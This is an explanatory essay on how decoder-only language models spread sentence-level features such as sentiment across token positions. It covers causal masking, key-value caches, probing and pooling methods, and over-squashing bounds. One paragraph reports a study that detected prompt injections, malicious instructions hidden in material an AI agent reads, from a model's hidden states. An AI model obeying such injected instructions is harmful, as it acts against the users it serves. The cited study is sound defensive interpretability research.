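# Why sentence-level features in decoder-only language models may be spread across token positions

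## How a decoder-only model reads a sentence

A decoder-only language model is a neural network that reads text from left to right and, at each point, predicts what comes next. OpenAI's GPT series, Meta's Llama and Mistral's models all have this design. They are transformers, a family of networks that *Attention Is All You Need* (Vaswani, Shazeer and colleagues, 2017) introduced for machine translation.

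Researchers often want to know whether such a model has registered some property of a whole sentence, for instance whether a film review is favourable. To find out, they examine the numbers that the model computes on its way to a prediction. The trouble is that the model computes a separate list of numbers for every word and punctuation mark, and the design sets none of these lists aside for the sentence as a whole. The property might sit in one of them, or in several. Working out which takes some knowledge of the machinery, and a single example is enough to show it:

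> The acting was superb, the script was dull, but I left happy.

### Tokens and hidden states

The first step cuts the text into tokens, the units of the model's fixed vocabulary. A token can be a word, part of a word or a punctuation mark. Under the splitting rule that OpenAI introduced with GPT-4o, which *Faster Superword Tokenization* (2026) sets out branch by branch, a space goes with the word after it and punctuation comes off separately, so both commas and the full stop stand alone. Some words then break into smaller pieces. Assuming that none does here, the sentence has 15 tokens:

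The (1) acting (2) was (3) superb (4) , (5) the (6) script (7) was (8) dull (9) , (10) but (11) I (12) left (13) happy (14) . (15)

The numbers are token positions. For each position, the model looks up the token's vector, which is a list of numbers. Pakniyat (2026), in *On the Multi-Index, Multi-Rate, and Multi-Phase Dynamics...*, takes GPT-2-small, a 2019 model, as the reference case. Its vocabulary holds 50,257 tokens, and each vector has 768 entries. GPT-2 then adds a second vector that depends only on the position. The two occurrences of "was" therefore have the same token vector but different starting vectors, because one is at position 3 and the other at position 8.

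These 15 vectors pass through a stack of layers, 12 of them in GPT-2-small. The vector at one position after one layer is called a hidden state. *A Primer on the Inner Workings of Transformer-based Language Models* (Ferrando, Sarti and colleagues, 2024) describes the hidden states at one position as a "residual stream", because each layer updates the vector by adding to it. Each layer makes two additions. Attention brings in information from other positions. The feed-forward step then transforms each vector separately. In GPT-2-small, it expands the 768 entries to 3,072, applies a nonlinear function and shrinks the result back to 768. It uses the same weights at every position, and the comma's vector does not affect how it transforms the vector of "but". Attention is therefore the only way information moves between positions while the model reads.

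### Attention and the causal mask

An attention head is one unit of the attention step, and GPT-2-small has 12 in every layer. Each head multiplies every hidden state by three learned matrices, which gives every position a query, a key and a value. Comparing one position's query with the keys of others yields a set of weights, and the head uses those weights to average the values. Written out for a text of $n$ tokens:

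$$s_{ij} = \frac{q_i \cdot k_j}{\sqrt{d_k}} + M_{ij}, \qquad a_{ij} = \frac{\exp(s_{ij})}{\sum_{p=1}^{n} \exp(s_{ip})}, \qquad o_i = \sum_{j=1}^{n} a_{ij}\, v_j$$

$$M_{ij} = 0 \ \text{ if } j \le i, \qquad M_{ij} = -\infty \ \text{ if } j > i$$

The index $i$ marks the position that receives information, and $j$ marks a position that might supply it. The vectors $q_i$, $k_j$ and $v_j$ are the query at $i$ and the key and value at $j$. The dot product $q_i \cdot k_j$ is large when the query and key point the same way. A query or key has $d_k$ entries, 64 in GPT-2-small, and dividing by $\sqrt{d_k}$ keeps the scores $s_{ij}$ from growing too large. The middle formula, the softmax, turns the scores into weights $a_{ij}$ that are never negative and add up to one, with $p$ running over all positions. The head's output at position $i$ is $o_i$. The model multiplies $o_i$ by another learned matrix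 and adds the result to the hidden state at $i$, along with the outputs of the other heads.

The term $M_{ij}$ is the causal mask. It leaves the score unchanged when position $j$ is at or before position $i$, and sets it to minus infinity when $j$ comes after $i$. The exponential of minus infinity is zero, so later positions get zero weight.

In *The Token Not Taken*, Hydari and Iqbal (2026) work through a toy example with three tokens, "refund order please". The query at "please" has dot products of 0.5, 1.0 and 0.2 with the three keys. After division by $\sqrt{2}$ and the softmax, the weights are about 0.31, 0.44 and 0.25, so the output at "please" gives the most weight to "order". If "order" had the same query, the mask would remove the third score, and the softmax would give the first two tokens weights of about 0.41 and 0.59.

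In the film review, the mask has these effects at three positions:

| Position | Token | Can attend to | Out of reach |
|---|---|---|---|
| 5 | first comma | The acting was superb , | the script was dull , but I left happy . |
| 11 | but | The acting was superb , the script was dull , but | I left happy . |
| 15 | full stop | the whole sentence | nothing in the sentence |

The mask limits which tokens each position can attend to, but the learned matrices determine how much weight each of those tokens gets, so the full stop could in principle give "superb" almost none. Information can also reach a token indirectly. By the second layer, the hidden state at the second comma may already contain a mixture of the nine tokens before it, so "but" can pick up information about the acting directly from "superb" or through that comma.

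Pakniyat proves that, because of the mask, adding a token to the end of a text never changes the hidden states at earlier positions, in any layer. The proof goes layer by layer. Before the first layer, each vector depends only on its own token and position, so a new token doesn't change the earlier ones. In each layer after that, the mask gives the new token zero weight at every earlier position, and all the other operations work on one position at a time. The hidden state at the first comma is therefore the same whether the reviewer goes on to "left happy" or asks for a refund.

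### What the training rewards

Developers train these models on next-token prediction. The probability of a whole text factors into a chain of conditional probabilities, one for each token given all the tokens before it:

$$P(t_1 t_2 t_3 \cdots t_n) = P(t_1)\; P(t_2 \mid t_1)\; P(t_3 \mid t_1 t_2) \cdots P(t_n \mid t_1 t_2 \cdots t_{n-1})$$

At each position, the model multiplies the last layer's hidden state by an output matrix to produce a score for every token in the vocabulary, and a softmax converts the scores into probabilities. Training adjusts the weights to raise the probability of the token that came next. In the example, the correct next token is "dull" at position 8 and the full stop at position 14. The model is trained on a separate prediction at every position, and the training data has no label marking the review as favourable on balance.

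Each hidden state can hold more than what helps predict the very next token. *Understanding the Emergence of Seemingly Useless Features in Next-Token Predictors* (Rofin, Naghiyev and Hahn, 2026) shows that prediction errors at later positions also shape what the model learns to compute at earlier positions, because the later positions attend to the earlier ones.

### A memory with one entry per token

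To write text, the model picks a token from the prediction at the last position, appends it and repeats. Earlier hidden states stay fixed, so the software stores the keys and values of all past positions in a key-value cache instead of recomputing them, and the new token's queries attend to this cache. Pakniyat shows that the cache and the new token together determine exactly the output that a fresh pass over the full text would give.

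So the cache is the model's working memory, and it grows with the text. In GPT-2-small, each token adds a 64-number key and a 64-number value for each of 12 heads in each of 12 layers, or 18,432 numbers in total. The cache for the film review holds 276,480 numbers. If the text continues, the computation at the next token can use the entries for "superb", "dull" and "happy" directly, so the vector at the full stop doesn't have to hold the whole sentence.

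Attention limits what a later position can retrieve. Tirosh, Amos and Geva (2026), in *Pretraining Latent Information Feedback Transformers with Teacher Supervision*, point out that it carries information only upwards, from one layer at an earlier position to the next layer at a later one. Later positions can use what the model computes at "but" in layer 10 only from layer 11 on. That information can reach their lower layers only through the token the model generates, and one token from a vocabulary of 100,000 carries at most about 17 bits.

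Recurrent networks, the standard language models before the transformer, store context differently. They read one token at a time and update a single hidden state, $h_t = f(x_t, h_{t-1})$, where $x_t$ is the current input and $h_{t-1}$ is the state from the previous step. Any information about "superb" must persist through eleven more updates to reach the full stop. *Key-Value Means* (2026) notes that as the text gets longer, a state of fixed size must represent more and more with the same capacity.

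The single state is convenient for finding sentiment, though. Radford, Jozefowicz and Sutskever (2017), in *Learning to Generate Reviews and Discovering Sentiment*, trained a recurrent network with 4,096 units to predict the next byte of Amazon product reviews, and called its hidden state an "online summary" of the text so far. They ran the network over IMDB film reviews and fitted a simple classifier to the state after the last byte. The classifier got 92.88% of the reviews right, and applying a threshold to a single unit of that state got 92.30%. They didn't have to choose which position in the text to examine, because the final state was all that the network had kept. The method did relatively worse on whole documents than on sentences, which Radford and colleagues attributed to the network attending mostly to the last few sentences.

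Transformers differ less from recurrent networks in practice than in theory. In *Transformers are Multi-State RNNs*, Oren, Hassid and colleagues (2024) treat a decoder-only model as a recurrent network with one state per token. Whenever the cache exceeded a set size, they deleted the entry with the lowest attention weight. On long books, three models of about 7 billion parameters predicted text almost as well with an eighth of the cache as with all of it. They needed about half the cache to answer questions about details in scientific papers. Many entries are evidently unnecessary for many purposes, but it remains unclear which ones carry the sentence-level information.

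### Encoders see the whole sentence

Encoders such as Google's BERT have no causal mask, so every token can attend to every other, as *Not All Attention Is Equal* (2026) explains. In such a model, the first comma in the film review could draw on "happy", and its hidden state would change if the end of the review changed. Any position could hold a verdict on the full sentence, and BERT has a special classification token at the front for this purpose. Leemann, Fastowski and colleagues (2024) write in *Attention Mechanisms Don't Learn Additive Models* that classifiers built on BERT usually use this first token, while those built on GPT-2 use the last, the only position that can attend to the whole input.

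Reading-comprehension tests show how much the mask matters. In *Lost in the Prompt Order*, Ok and Lee (2026) gave 21 decoder-only models multiple-choice questions about a passage. The models averaged 69.26% when the passage came first and 54.54% when it came after the question and answer options, a drop of 14.72 points. Encoders dropped only 0.02 points, but they also had a different training task and answered by filling in a blank, so the comparison doesn't isolate the effect of the mask. A second experiment does this better. Ok and Lee kept the passage first but blocked attention from the options to the passage, and the decoder-only models' accuracy fell to 42.46%. The models could no longer work the passage into the hidden states of the options, and the final position's access to the full passage did not make up for this.

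### Reading a property out with a probe

Researchers usually look for a property in hidden states with a probe, which *What LLM Forecasters Know but Don't Say* (2026) defines as a small classifier trained on the frozen activations of a larger model. Linear probes date back to *Understanding intermediate layers using linear classifier probes* (2016), which used them to compare the layers of a network. To probe for sentiment, a researcher runs a few thousand labelled reviews through the model, saves a hidden state $h$ from each, and fits a vector $w$ and a number $b$ so that $w \cdot h + b$ is positive for favourable reviews and negative for the others.

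Such a probe takes one vector, but the film review has 15 in every layer. Pooling is any rule for reducing many vectors to one. Last-token pooling keeps only the final token's hidden state. Mean pooling averages the hidden states of all positions. Max pooling takes the highest value across all positions for each entry of the vector. The choice can change the result. *Measuring Concept Content in Text from LLM Activations* (2026) compared the three on detecting environmental, social and governance topics in text, and found that last-token pooling did best on the environmental task and max pooling on the other two.

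It is not obvious which position a probe should read to find the sentiment of the film review sentence. The words with the plainest sentiment are at positions 4, 9 and 14. The full stop is the only token that comes after all of them, but at that position the model is trained to predict how the next sentence begins. The commas are also candidates, since Tigges, Hollinsworth and colleagues (2023) found in *Linear Representations of Sentiment in Large Language Models* that models summarise sentiment even at tokens that have none of their own, such as punctuation and names.

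## What it means for a feature to be global and distributed

Which token position a probe should read depends on what kind of property sentiment is and where the model represents it. Sentiment is global because it is a property of the whole sentence, but the model can still represent a global property at a single position. The feature is distributed only if the model represents it across several positions.

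### Global features

A global feature is a property that has one value for a whole text. It is a function $F(t_1, \dots, t_n)$ of all the tokens, for example $F = 1$ for a favourable review and $F = 0$ for an unfavourable one. A local feature has a separate value at each token, such as whether "left" is a verb. Determining whether it is a verb takes some context, since "left" can also be a direction, but the label applies only to that word.

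Bhalla, Oesterling and colleagues (2025) make a similar distinction in *Temporal Sparse Autoencoders*. They work with sparse autoencoders, networks that rewrite a hidden state as a sum of a few features from a large learned dictionary. In their scheme, global variables such as meaning and intent don't depend on the specific token, while local variables such as a word's grammatical gender do. They also assume a global variable stays nearly constant from one token to the next. In a sentence about photosynthesis, a feature for plant biology should be active throughout, while a feature for plural nouns should be active only at words like "plants".

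That assumption suits topic. It doesn't suit the film review, where the evidence about sentiment changes direction twice. Global features differ in how a text settles them, and it helps to separate three cases:

- **Properties that add up over words.** Much of sentiment works this way. "Superb" pushes the total up, "dull" pushes it down, and often no single word decides the matter.
- **Properties evident almost everywhere.** The topic of the review is fairly clear from "acting" at position 2, and "script" confirms it.
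- **Properties fixed by one late word or by structure.** Replacing the full stop after "I left happy" with a question mark turns a statement into a question. A "not" can reverse a judgement.

One sentence can have features of all these kinds. Kirsanov, Chou and colleagues (2025), in *The Geometry of Prompting*, built a dataset in which every sentence has a sentiment, a topic and an intent. In one example, the writer attributes a favourite team's victory to its constant fumbling of the ball. The words "team" and "ball" both indicate that the topic is sport. No single word shows that the intent is sarcastic, so a reader has to notice that the praise doesn't fit how the team played.

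### Positions, neurons and layers

In neural network research, "distributed" often means spread over many neurons. A property could depend on one entry of a hidden state or on a weighted combination of hundreds. In Radford and colleagues' recurrent network, nearly all of the readable sentiment was in one unit. Tigges and colleagues found that the sentiment direction in GPT-2-small is not sparse, so many entries contribute to it. Both results are about entries within a single vector, so they don't show how many of the 15 vectors in the film review carry sentiment.

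Being spread across layers is different from being spread across token positions. In *LLaMAs Have Feelings Too*, Di Palma, De Bellis and colleagues (2025) probed three Llama models with 1, 3 and 8 billion parameters. Positive and negative sentiment was easiest to read in the middle layers, where the best probes reached about 90% accuracy, while specific emotions such as joy and anger were easier to find in early layers. These differences between layers could all occur at a single token position, so showing that a feature is distributed across positions requires comparing positions within the same layer.

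Every global feature is trivially distributed before the first layer, because each vector represents only the token at its position, and the words that bear on sentiment are at different positions. The claim is more interesting for later layers, where attention could already have gathered the evidence in one place.

### What a probe can decode and what the model uses

When a probe succeeds at some position, the information is present there in a form the probe can decode, but the model's later computation may not use it.

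In *Persistent Sparse Autoencoders*, Luo, Espinosa Zarlenga and Jamnik (2026) gave Gemma-2-2B, a small Google model, transcripts of an AI agent at work. Some contained a prompt injection, which is a malicious instruction hidden in material that the agent reads. Probes could detect the injection from the model's hidden states, but the researchers note that this did not establish that the information affected the model's judgement. To test whether it did, they added a question asking whether an injection had occurred, and shifted the hidden state at the question's last token along a direction built from features that the probe had identified. For long-lasting features, the shift changed the model's preference between "yes" and "no" consistently in the expected direction.

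Even that result shows only that the direction matters at the last token of the question, not which earlier positions the model drew on. A probe's failure is equally hard to interpret, because the model may store the property in a form that a linear classifier can't read.

### Five patterns

In a toy version of the film review, "The acting was superb" scores +2, "the script was dull" scores −3, and "but I left happy" scores +2. The total is +1, so the review is mildly favourable. The running totals after each clause are +2, −1 and +1.

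No single clause score equals the total. Two have the right sign, including the last, so a probe that read only the last clause would classify this review correctly, but partly by luck. If the acting had been merely decent, with a score of +0.5, the total would be −0.5, but the last clause would still score +2.

Suppose a perfect probe reads any score the model holds at each position. Each of the five ways of recording the feature would give a different trace. The row for repeated copies uses topic instead of sentiment, with 1 meaning "film". The last column shows the score at the final token of a later prompt, such as "Overall, the review is".

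| Pattern | superb | first comma | dull | second comma | happy | full stop | later prompt |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Evidence at the telling words | +2 | 0 | −3 | 0 | +2 | 0 | 0 |
| Running estimate | +2 | +2 | −1 | −1 | +1 | +1 | +1 |
| Summaries at clause ends | 0 | +2 | 0 | −3 | 0 | +2 | 0 |
| Repeated copies (topic) | 1 | 1 | 1 | 1 | 1 | 1 | 1 |
| Assembly at the point of need | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 | +1 |

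If a model encodes evidence of sentiment only at the words that convey it, a probe for the text's overall sentiment will do better than chance only at those words. Sofroniew, Kauvar and colleagues (2026), in *Emotion Concepts and their Function in a Large Language Model*, found something close to this in Anthropic's Claude Sonnet 4.5. They used short stories to derive directions for 171 emotions. The directions were most active in the parts of a story that expressed or implied the emotion, and the researchers call them mainly "local". Experimenters can easily miss such a pattern if they average probe results by token position. Token 9 might be "dull" in one review and "the" in the next, so the average over many reviews would look flat across positions.

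With a running estimate, accuracy climbs through the text and is highest at the end. Rofin and colleagues created a clear example by training small transformers on sequences that began with random tokens and continued with copies of whichever of those tokens had been most frequent. During the random part, the most frequent token so far doesn't help predict the next one, but probes could still read it from the hidden states at those positions.

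Summaries at clause ends would produce peaks at punctuation, as Tigges and colleagues found for sentiment. A peak's content matters as much as its height. In the table, the full stop summarises only the last clause, so a probe on it would give +2 instead of +1. Punctuation can carry quite specific content. *A Unifying Perspective on Language Model Representations* (2026) reports that probes on a language model's full-stop token recovered the sentence's subject, verb and object with high accuracy. Luo and colleagues found that long-lasting features become active at punctuation and conjunctions more often than the frequency of those tokens would predict, while short-lived features tend to become active at nouns. They add that where a feature activates doesn't reveal what it encodes.

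Repeated copies make a probe succeed at nearly every position once the property is evident. Reading more positions then helps only by averaging out noise. Luo and colleagues measured how long a feature's signal lasts. If $p_t$ is the strength of the hidden state at token $t$ along the feature's direction, its persistence after $\tau$ further tokens is

$$R(\tau) = \frac{E[\,p_{t+\tau} \mid \text{active at } t\,] - E[p]}{E[\,p_t \mid \text{active at } t\,] - E[p]}$$

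where $E$ denotes an average over tokens. A value of 1 means that the signal is as strong as when the feature activated, and 0 means that it has returned to its usual level. The signal faded more slowly in continuous documents than in sequences of sentences spliced from different documents, so part of the persistence reflects what the document as a whole is about. It also varied a great deal between features. When Luo and colleagues trained autoencoders to learn a duration for each feature, most features turned out to be short-lived and a small minority long-lived. A single model can evidently record different properties in different ways.

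Emotional context also seems to leave weak copies at later tokens. Sofroniew and colleagues compared two messages in which a marriage had been going either "really hard" or "really good", followed by identical words about an anniversary party. In late layers, activation along the "happy" direction still differed at those shared words, though only slightly by the end.

If the model assembles the total only when it is needed, the probe fails to find it anywhere in the sentence, then suddenly succeeds at the later point where it is needed. The clearest example comes from *Do Language Models Track Entities Across State Changes?* (Tang, Zhao and colleagues, 2026), which gave CodeLlama-13B descriptions of seven boxes and their contents. Further sentences put objects in, removed them or moved them, and the text ended with an incomplete statement such as "Box 1 contains the". The two rival hypotheses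 were that the model updates a record of all the boxes as it reads, or that it collects the relevant facts only when the text names a box.

Linear probes trained on the hidden state at the final "the" reached nearly 0.9 accuracy in predicting whether an object was in the named box, against 0.5 for guessing. Probes for the location of every object stayed below 0.3 on the objects the text had mentioned, against about 0.12 for guessing. The state of individual boxes was also not readable from the sentences describing the changes. These results favour late collection, at least for information that a linear probe can read.

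When a text described two people with different emotions and then mentioned one of them again, Sofroniew and colleagues saw that person's emotion reappear in the later layers at the new mention. They also trained a probe to find a direction that reflects a speaker's emotion at every token. It did well on most of their test dialogues, but on ordinary documents it responded most strongly to passages with little emotional content. They suggest that any lasting emotional state may exist only implicitly in keys and values, from which attention can recall it.

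A model can show more than one of these patterns. If its hidden states match the row for telling words or the row for clause ends, it must also work out the overall sentiment at the end of "Overall, the review is" to complete the sentence sensibly.

### Repeated, complementary and jointly encoded information

How much a probe gains from reading several positions depends on how their contents relate. Let $I(F; h_i)$ be the information, in bits, that the hidden state at position $i$ gives about the feature $F$. It is zero when $h_i$ does not help predict $F$. We can compare it with $I(F; h_1, \dots, h_n)$, the information that all positions together give about $F$.

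Information is repeated when several positions each give as much as the whole set. It is complementary when single positions give some information but less than the whole set, as with the three clause scores. It is jointly encoded when the whole set gives information but no single position does.

*What LLM Forecasters Know but Don't Say* claims that pooling "recovers signal that no single position retains", which is a stronger claim than that several positions carry the same signal. Better accuracy from pooling wouldn't establish this by itself, since averaging several noisy copies of one signal also improves accuracy. One would have to show that the positions contain different information.

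Joint encoding is the hard case. Suppose two positions each hold one random bit, and the label is their exclusive-or, which is 1 when the bits differ and 0 when they match:

| First bit | Second bit | Sum | Label |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| 0 | 1 | 1 | 1 |
| 1 | 0 | 1 | 1 |
| 1 | 1 | 2 | 0 |

All four rows are equally likely. Whatever the first bit is, the label is 1 half the time, so a probe on that position gets 50% accuracy. The same goes for the second bit. Adding the bits and applying a single threshold classifies at most three of the four rows correctly, or 75%. Mean pooling only halves the sum, so it does no better. Weighting the two bits differently doesn't help either, because no straight line separates the two labels.

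The positions together determine the label, and a probe that could multiply the two bits would classify every case correctly. So pooling can fail to recover a distributed feature. More elaborate pooling doesn't necessarily fix this. *What LLM Forecasters Know but Don't Say* also uses covariance pooling, which multiplies entries within each position's vector and then averages the products over positions. This method never multiplies an entry at one position by an entry at another, as exclusive-or requires.

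Sarcasm has roughly this structure. In the sentence about the fumbling team, one part describes bad conduct and another gives a favourable verdict. Either part could appear in a sincere sentence, so only the mismatch between them signals sarcasm. An average of "bad conduct" and "good verdict" may look much like the average for a sincere mixed review.

In a transformer, unlike in the toy example, the later position can attend to the earlier one, and the feed-forward step can then compute the mismatch there. After that, the later position alone is enough to detect the mismatch. Studies of negation show this happening across layers. Sofroniew and colleagues found that in early layers, the word for an emotion activated the matching direction about equally after "feeling" and "not feeling". By late layers, activation in the negated version had dropped to nearly zero. Tigges and colleagues measured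 sentiment in GPT-2-small along a direction obtained by clustering. They tested 27 negated phrases, such as "Don't doubt it", and found that the sentiment reading at the negated word changed sign between the first and tenth layers in 96% of them. A probe would therefore need to combine positions to handle these phrases in early layers, but might not need to in late layers.

### The argument for distribution

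The case for expecting global features to be spread over positions has four premises:

1. **Limited view.** The hidden state at a position can depend only on the tokens up to and including that position.
2. **No reserved position.** A decoder-only model has no classification token whose purpose is to represent the whole input.
3. **No target for a summary.** The training loss scores predictions of the next token and has no term for how well any hidden state summarises the sentence.
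4. **Later access.** Later positions can attend to earlier ones, so the model can leave evidence where it is and retrieve it when a prediction depends on it.

**Conclusion:** a global feature may be distributed across positions.

Kirsanov and colleagues make this argument briefly in a methods appendix. They write that sentence-level features "might be distributed" over intermediate tokens because attention is masked and there is no classification token. They give this as a reason for averaging hidden states over the sentence, hoping that word-specific features cancel out and global ones survive. They didn't test that idea directly, but they did compare the sentence average with the last token of the prompt in Llama 3.1 8B. The two responded differently to prompting, so they aren't interchangeable. Adding worked examples made the sentiment categories easier to separate in the sentence average,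 in early and middle layers. A plain instruction had little effect on the sentence average but improved separation at the last token.

The conclusion is only that sentence-level features may be spread across positions, because all four premises could be true of a model that gathers everything at the full stop. Under the limited view premise, a model cannot fully determine such a feature before the deciding word, but this restriction does not apply at the last position. Under the other premises, the model has no obvious place for a summary, no direct reward for making one and no penalty for lacking one, but it could still make one.

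*WPN* (2024) draws the opposite conclusion from the same mask. It argues that because each token attends only to earlier ones, only the last token contains the information of the entire sentence. This conflates what a position can attend to with what it has stored. Yet *WPN* also objects that reading only the last token discards the earlier ones and loses meaning, and it adopts an average over all positions that gives later ones more weight.

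The limited capacity of a single vector is another reason to expect some features to be spread across token positions. *Understanding the Failure Modes of Transformers* (2025) argues that the last token suffers most from "over-squashing", the compression of information from many tokens into one vector. This is a real constraint when the vector must hold the contents of seven boxes, but a weak one when it must hold the sentiment of a review, which takes a single bit.

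Next-token prediction rewards a summary of the sentence wherever the next word depends on one, and ordinary text contains many such places. The statement in *A System 1 Decision Model for Medical Multiple-Choice Questions* (2026) that a decoder's last hidden state "is not trained to summarise a sentence" therefore needs qualification. The paper also describes PromptEOL, a method that places the sentence in a prompt asking for its meaning in one word. The hidden state at the end of that prompt is a usable representation of the sentence, without any extra training.

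The premises therefore can't settle individual cases. Di Palma and colleagues illustrate the risk of last-token probes with "My name is XYZ and I'm happy" and its reversal, "I'm happy because my name is XYZ". In the second sentence, the name comes last and has no sentiment of its own, but its hidden state can still contain information from "happy". Only an experiment can show whether it does.

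## What causal masking allows each position to know

The limited view premise holds that a hidden state can depend only on the tokens up to and including its own position. Pakniyat's layer-by-layer proof establishes this for every layer. If $h_i^{(\ell)}$ is the hidden state at position $i$ after layer $\ell$, then

$$h_i^{(\ell)} = f_i^{(\ell)}(t_1, t_2, \dots, t_i)$$

and no token after $t_i$ appears on the right-hand side. When two texts begin with the same $i$ tokens, the model therefore computes exactly the same vector at position $i$ for both. Any probe on that vector gives both texts the same answer, so if they differ in the property, the probe must be wrong about one of them.

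*KV-Embedding* (Tang and Yang, 2026) gives the example "the bank of the river". The vector at "bank" is the same whether "river" or "Scotland" follows, so it can't encode whether the word means a riverside or a financial institution. The model can represent the correct meaning only at "river" or a later token.

The same is true of sentiment when the last clause determines it. Suppose the film review ended "but I left bored" instead of "but I left happy". The first 13 tokens would be the same in both versions, and so would the hidden states at those positions in every layer.

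Those positions can still hold a guess. "But" after a criticism makes praise likely, and a model that predicts the next word has some use for that expectation. If 70% of reviews with this beginning turned out favourable, the best possible probe at "left" would always answer "favourable" for them and be right 70% of the time. More generally, a hidden state can't give more information about a feature $F$ than its prefix does:

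$$I(F; h_i) \le I(F; t_1, \dots, t_i)$$

In ordinary text, the early words of a sentence are often good evidence about the whole. A probe can therefore do well at an early position even though the mask blocks that position from later words. A clean test of this limit requires sentences that begin with the same words and then differ.

### A test with Greek word order

In *Late Transformer Layers Recode Syntax Canonically*, Zacharopoulos, Tsoukala and colleagues (2026) built sentences of this kind in Modern Greek. Greek nouns and articles have case endings that mark who does what, so a verb can come before or after its subject without changing the meaning. Both sentences in one pair mean "The teacher that the student likes is leaving", but the relative clause has the order "the student likes" in one and "likes the student" in the other. Both begin with the Greek for "The teacher that" and end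 with the verb for "is leaving". The main experiment used 128 template-generated sentences, four for each of 32 balanced combinations of grammatical features.

The researchers ran the sentences through Llama-Krikri-8B-Base, a Greek and English model based on Llama-3.1-8B. In each layer, they separated the hidden states up to and including "that" from the hidden states after it. They reduced each group to four statistics (mean, variance, skewness and kurtosis) and trained a logistic regression probe to tell the two word orders apart. They scored the probe by the area under the ROC curve, which is the chance that it ranks a random sentence of one type above a random sentence of the other, so guessing scores 0.5.

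At token positions before the clause, the probe performed at chance in every layer. After the clause, it beat chance from the early layers onward (p < 0.01), did best in the middle layers and fell back towards chance in the last ones. The pattern was the same with a larger set of 1,024 sentences and in two related models.

The result before the clause follows from the causal mask. Both members of a pair have the same tokens up to "that", so no probe could have separated them there. This result confirms that the stimuli and the model behave as the theory requires.

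The result after the clause is less informative about position. The four statistics pool all the later tokens, including the words whose order differs, so they can't show whether the final verb encoded the order. They also discard most of what the vectors contain, which might explain some of the late decline. The model's encoding of order also changes with depth, so a probe that fails in one layer may only have learned the encoding used in another. When Zacharopoulos and colleagues took a probe trained on layers 20 to 31 and applied it to early layers, it labelled 99.3% of the verb-first sentences as subject-first.

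### The last position has no such limit

All of this applies only to positions before the deciding word. At the full stop of the film review, the prefix is the entire sentence, so the mask allows a model to compute the sentiment there and represent it nowhere else. The mask arguably favours that arrangement, because when the last clause settles a property, only the final positions can represent it correctly.

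In *Label Supervised LLaMA Finetuning*, Li, Li and colleagues (2023) describe the last token as "the only token that encodes all the historical information", and they trained Llama-2-7B to classify sentences from its vector. On a five-way sentiment task, this reached 62.31% accuracy, compared with 58.79% for max pooling and 53.80% for averaging. The result shows what the last position can hold after training for this task, which may be more than it holds in an off-the-shelf model. Tang and Yang, who did no such training, also found sentiment easiest to decode from the last token's keys and values.

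This objection is correct about the mask. Masking prevents early positions from receiving information about later tokens, but it doesn't force a feature to be spread over several positions. There must be a further reason to expect spreading, for example that collecting everything in one vector is difficult. Access to all the earlier positions doesn't ensure that the final position can gather what it needs. In Ok and Lee's reading-comprehension experiment, the final position could attend to the whole passage, yet accuracy dropped sharply when the answer options could not attend to it.

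### Counting routes into one vector

*Transformers need glasses! Information over-squashing in language tasks* (Barbero, Banino and colleagues, 2024) analyses this difficulty. "Over-squashing" comes from research on graph neural networks, which pass messages between the nodes of a graph. When one vector must combine messages from many nodes, each message may have little effect on it. In a decoder-only model, the bottleneck is the vector at the last position.

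Barbero and colleagues ask how much that final vector, $y_n$, changes when the input vector at position $i$, written $v_i$, changes slightly. With the indices tidied, their bound for a model with $L$ layers is

$$\left\| \frac{\partial y_n}{\partial v_i} \right\| \;\le\; C \sum_{i = k_0 \le k_1 \le \cdots \le k_L = n} \;\; \prod_{\ell=1}^{L} \bar a^{(\ell)}_{k_\ell,\, k_{\ell-1}}$$

The sum runs over routes. A route gives the position of the information from token $i$ after each layer. Because of the mask, the information can only stay where it is or move to a later position. Each step has a strength $\bar a$, which is the attention weight for that step, rescaled to account for normalisation. A step that stays in place gets an extra 1 because the layer adds its output to the existing hidden state. The strength of a route is the product of the strengths of its steps, and $C$ is a constant.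 The derivation treats the attention weights as independent of the input and normalisation as a fixed rescaling.

In a two-layer model with four tokens, information from token 2 can reach position 4 by three routes, because it can be at position 2, 3 or 4 after the first layer. Information from token 4 has one route, which is to remain at position 4 through both layers. In general, the number of routes from token $i$ to position $n$ through $L$ layers is $\binom{n-i+L-1}{L-1}$.

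| Routes to position 4 | Token 1 | Token 2 | Token 3 | Token 4 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Two layers | 4 | 3 | 2 | 1 |
| Three layers | 10 | 6 | 3 | 1 |

Early tokens have more routes through the network than late ones, and the difference grows with depth. In the 12 layers of GPT-2-small, "superb" has 705,432 routes to the full stop of the film review, and "happy" has 12. Barbero and colleagues conclude that information from early tokens has more opportunity to survive. *On the Emergence of Position Bias in Transformers* (2025) similarly shows that causal masking biases deep networks towards early positions, because later layers attend to representations of early tokens that already include context. Position encodings that favour nearby tokens offset part of this bias. *Understanding the Failure Modes of Transformers* calls the disadvantage of late tokens the "runway problem", because they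 have less room to spread and refine their information before the text ends.

Barbero and colleagues found some direct evidence of loss. They gave Gemini 1.5, a Google model from 2024, a row of ones ending in a zero and asked for the last digit. By 300 digits, it had begun to answer "one". It did better when the zero came first and the question was about the first digit. They also compared the last position's vectors in Gemma 7B for two rows of ones, one a digit longer than the other. At around 50 digits, the two vectors were almost identical to within the precision of the computer's arithmetic. In a similar copying task, putting a comma after every third digit kept the vectors apart.

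Long rows of the same digit are an extreme case, though. They show that the last vector can lose a detail, but these experiments give no evidence that it would lose the sentiment of a short review.

### Why route counts do not measure what a model carries

A count of routes treats them all as equally strong, but a route through a near-zero attention weight carries almost nothing. If influence were proportional to the number of routes, "superb" would outweigh "happy" at the full stop by nearly 59,000 to one, which is absurd for a model that has learned anything about reviews. The bound is also only an upper limit on influence.

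Herasimchyk, Labryga and colleagues (2026), in *A Structural Theory of Position Bias in Transformers*, use a model that gives routes more realistic weights. For each layer they write

$$R = (1 - \lambda)\, I + \lambda A$$

Here $A$ is the matrix of attention weights, $I$ is the identity matrix, which leaves information where it is, and $\lambda$ is the share of the update that comes from attention. Multiplying the matrices from all layers gives each input token's share of the influence on the last position.

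The four-token example shows how $\lambda$ changes each token's share. If there are two layers and each position attends equally to every token it can reach, attention alone ($\lambda = 1$) gives tokens 1 to 4 shares of 52%, 27%, 15% and 6%, roughly in line with the route counts. With $\lambda = \tfrac{1}{2}$, the shares are 26%, 19%, 16% and 39%. The routes haven't changed, but the last token now has the largest share and the third has the smallest.

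Earlier theory considered attention alone and predicted that all influence would collapse onto the first token as layers accumulate. Herasimchyk and colleagues prove that with residual connections, later tokens keep some influence if the sum of the $\lambda$ values over infinitely many layers is finite, but the collapse still happens if the sum grows without limit. Real models have a few dozen layers, so the influence profile at that depth is what matters in practice.

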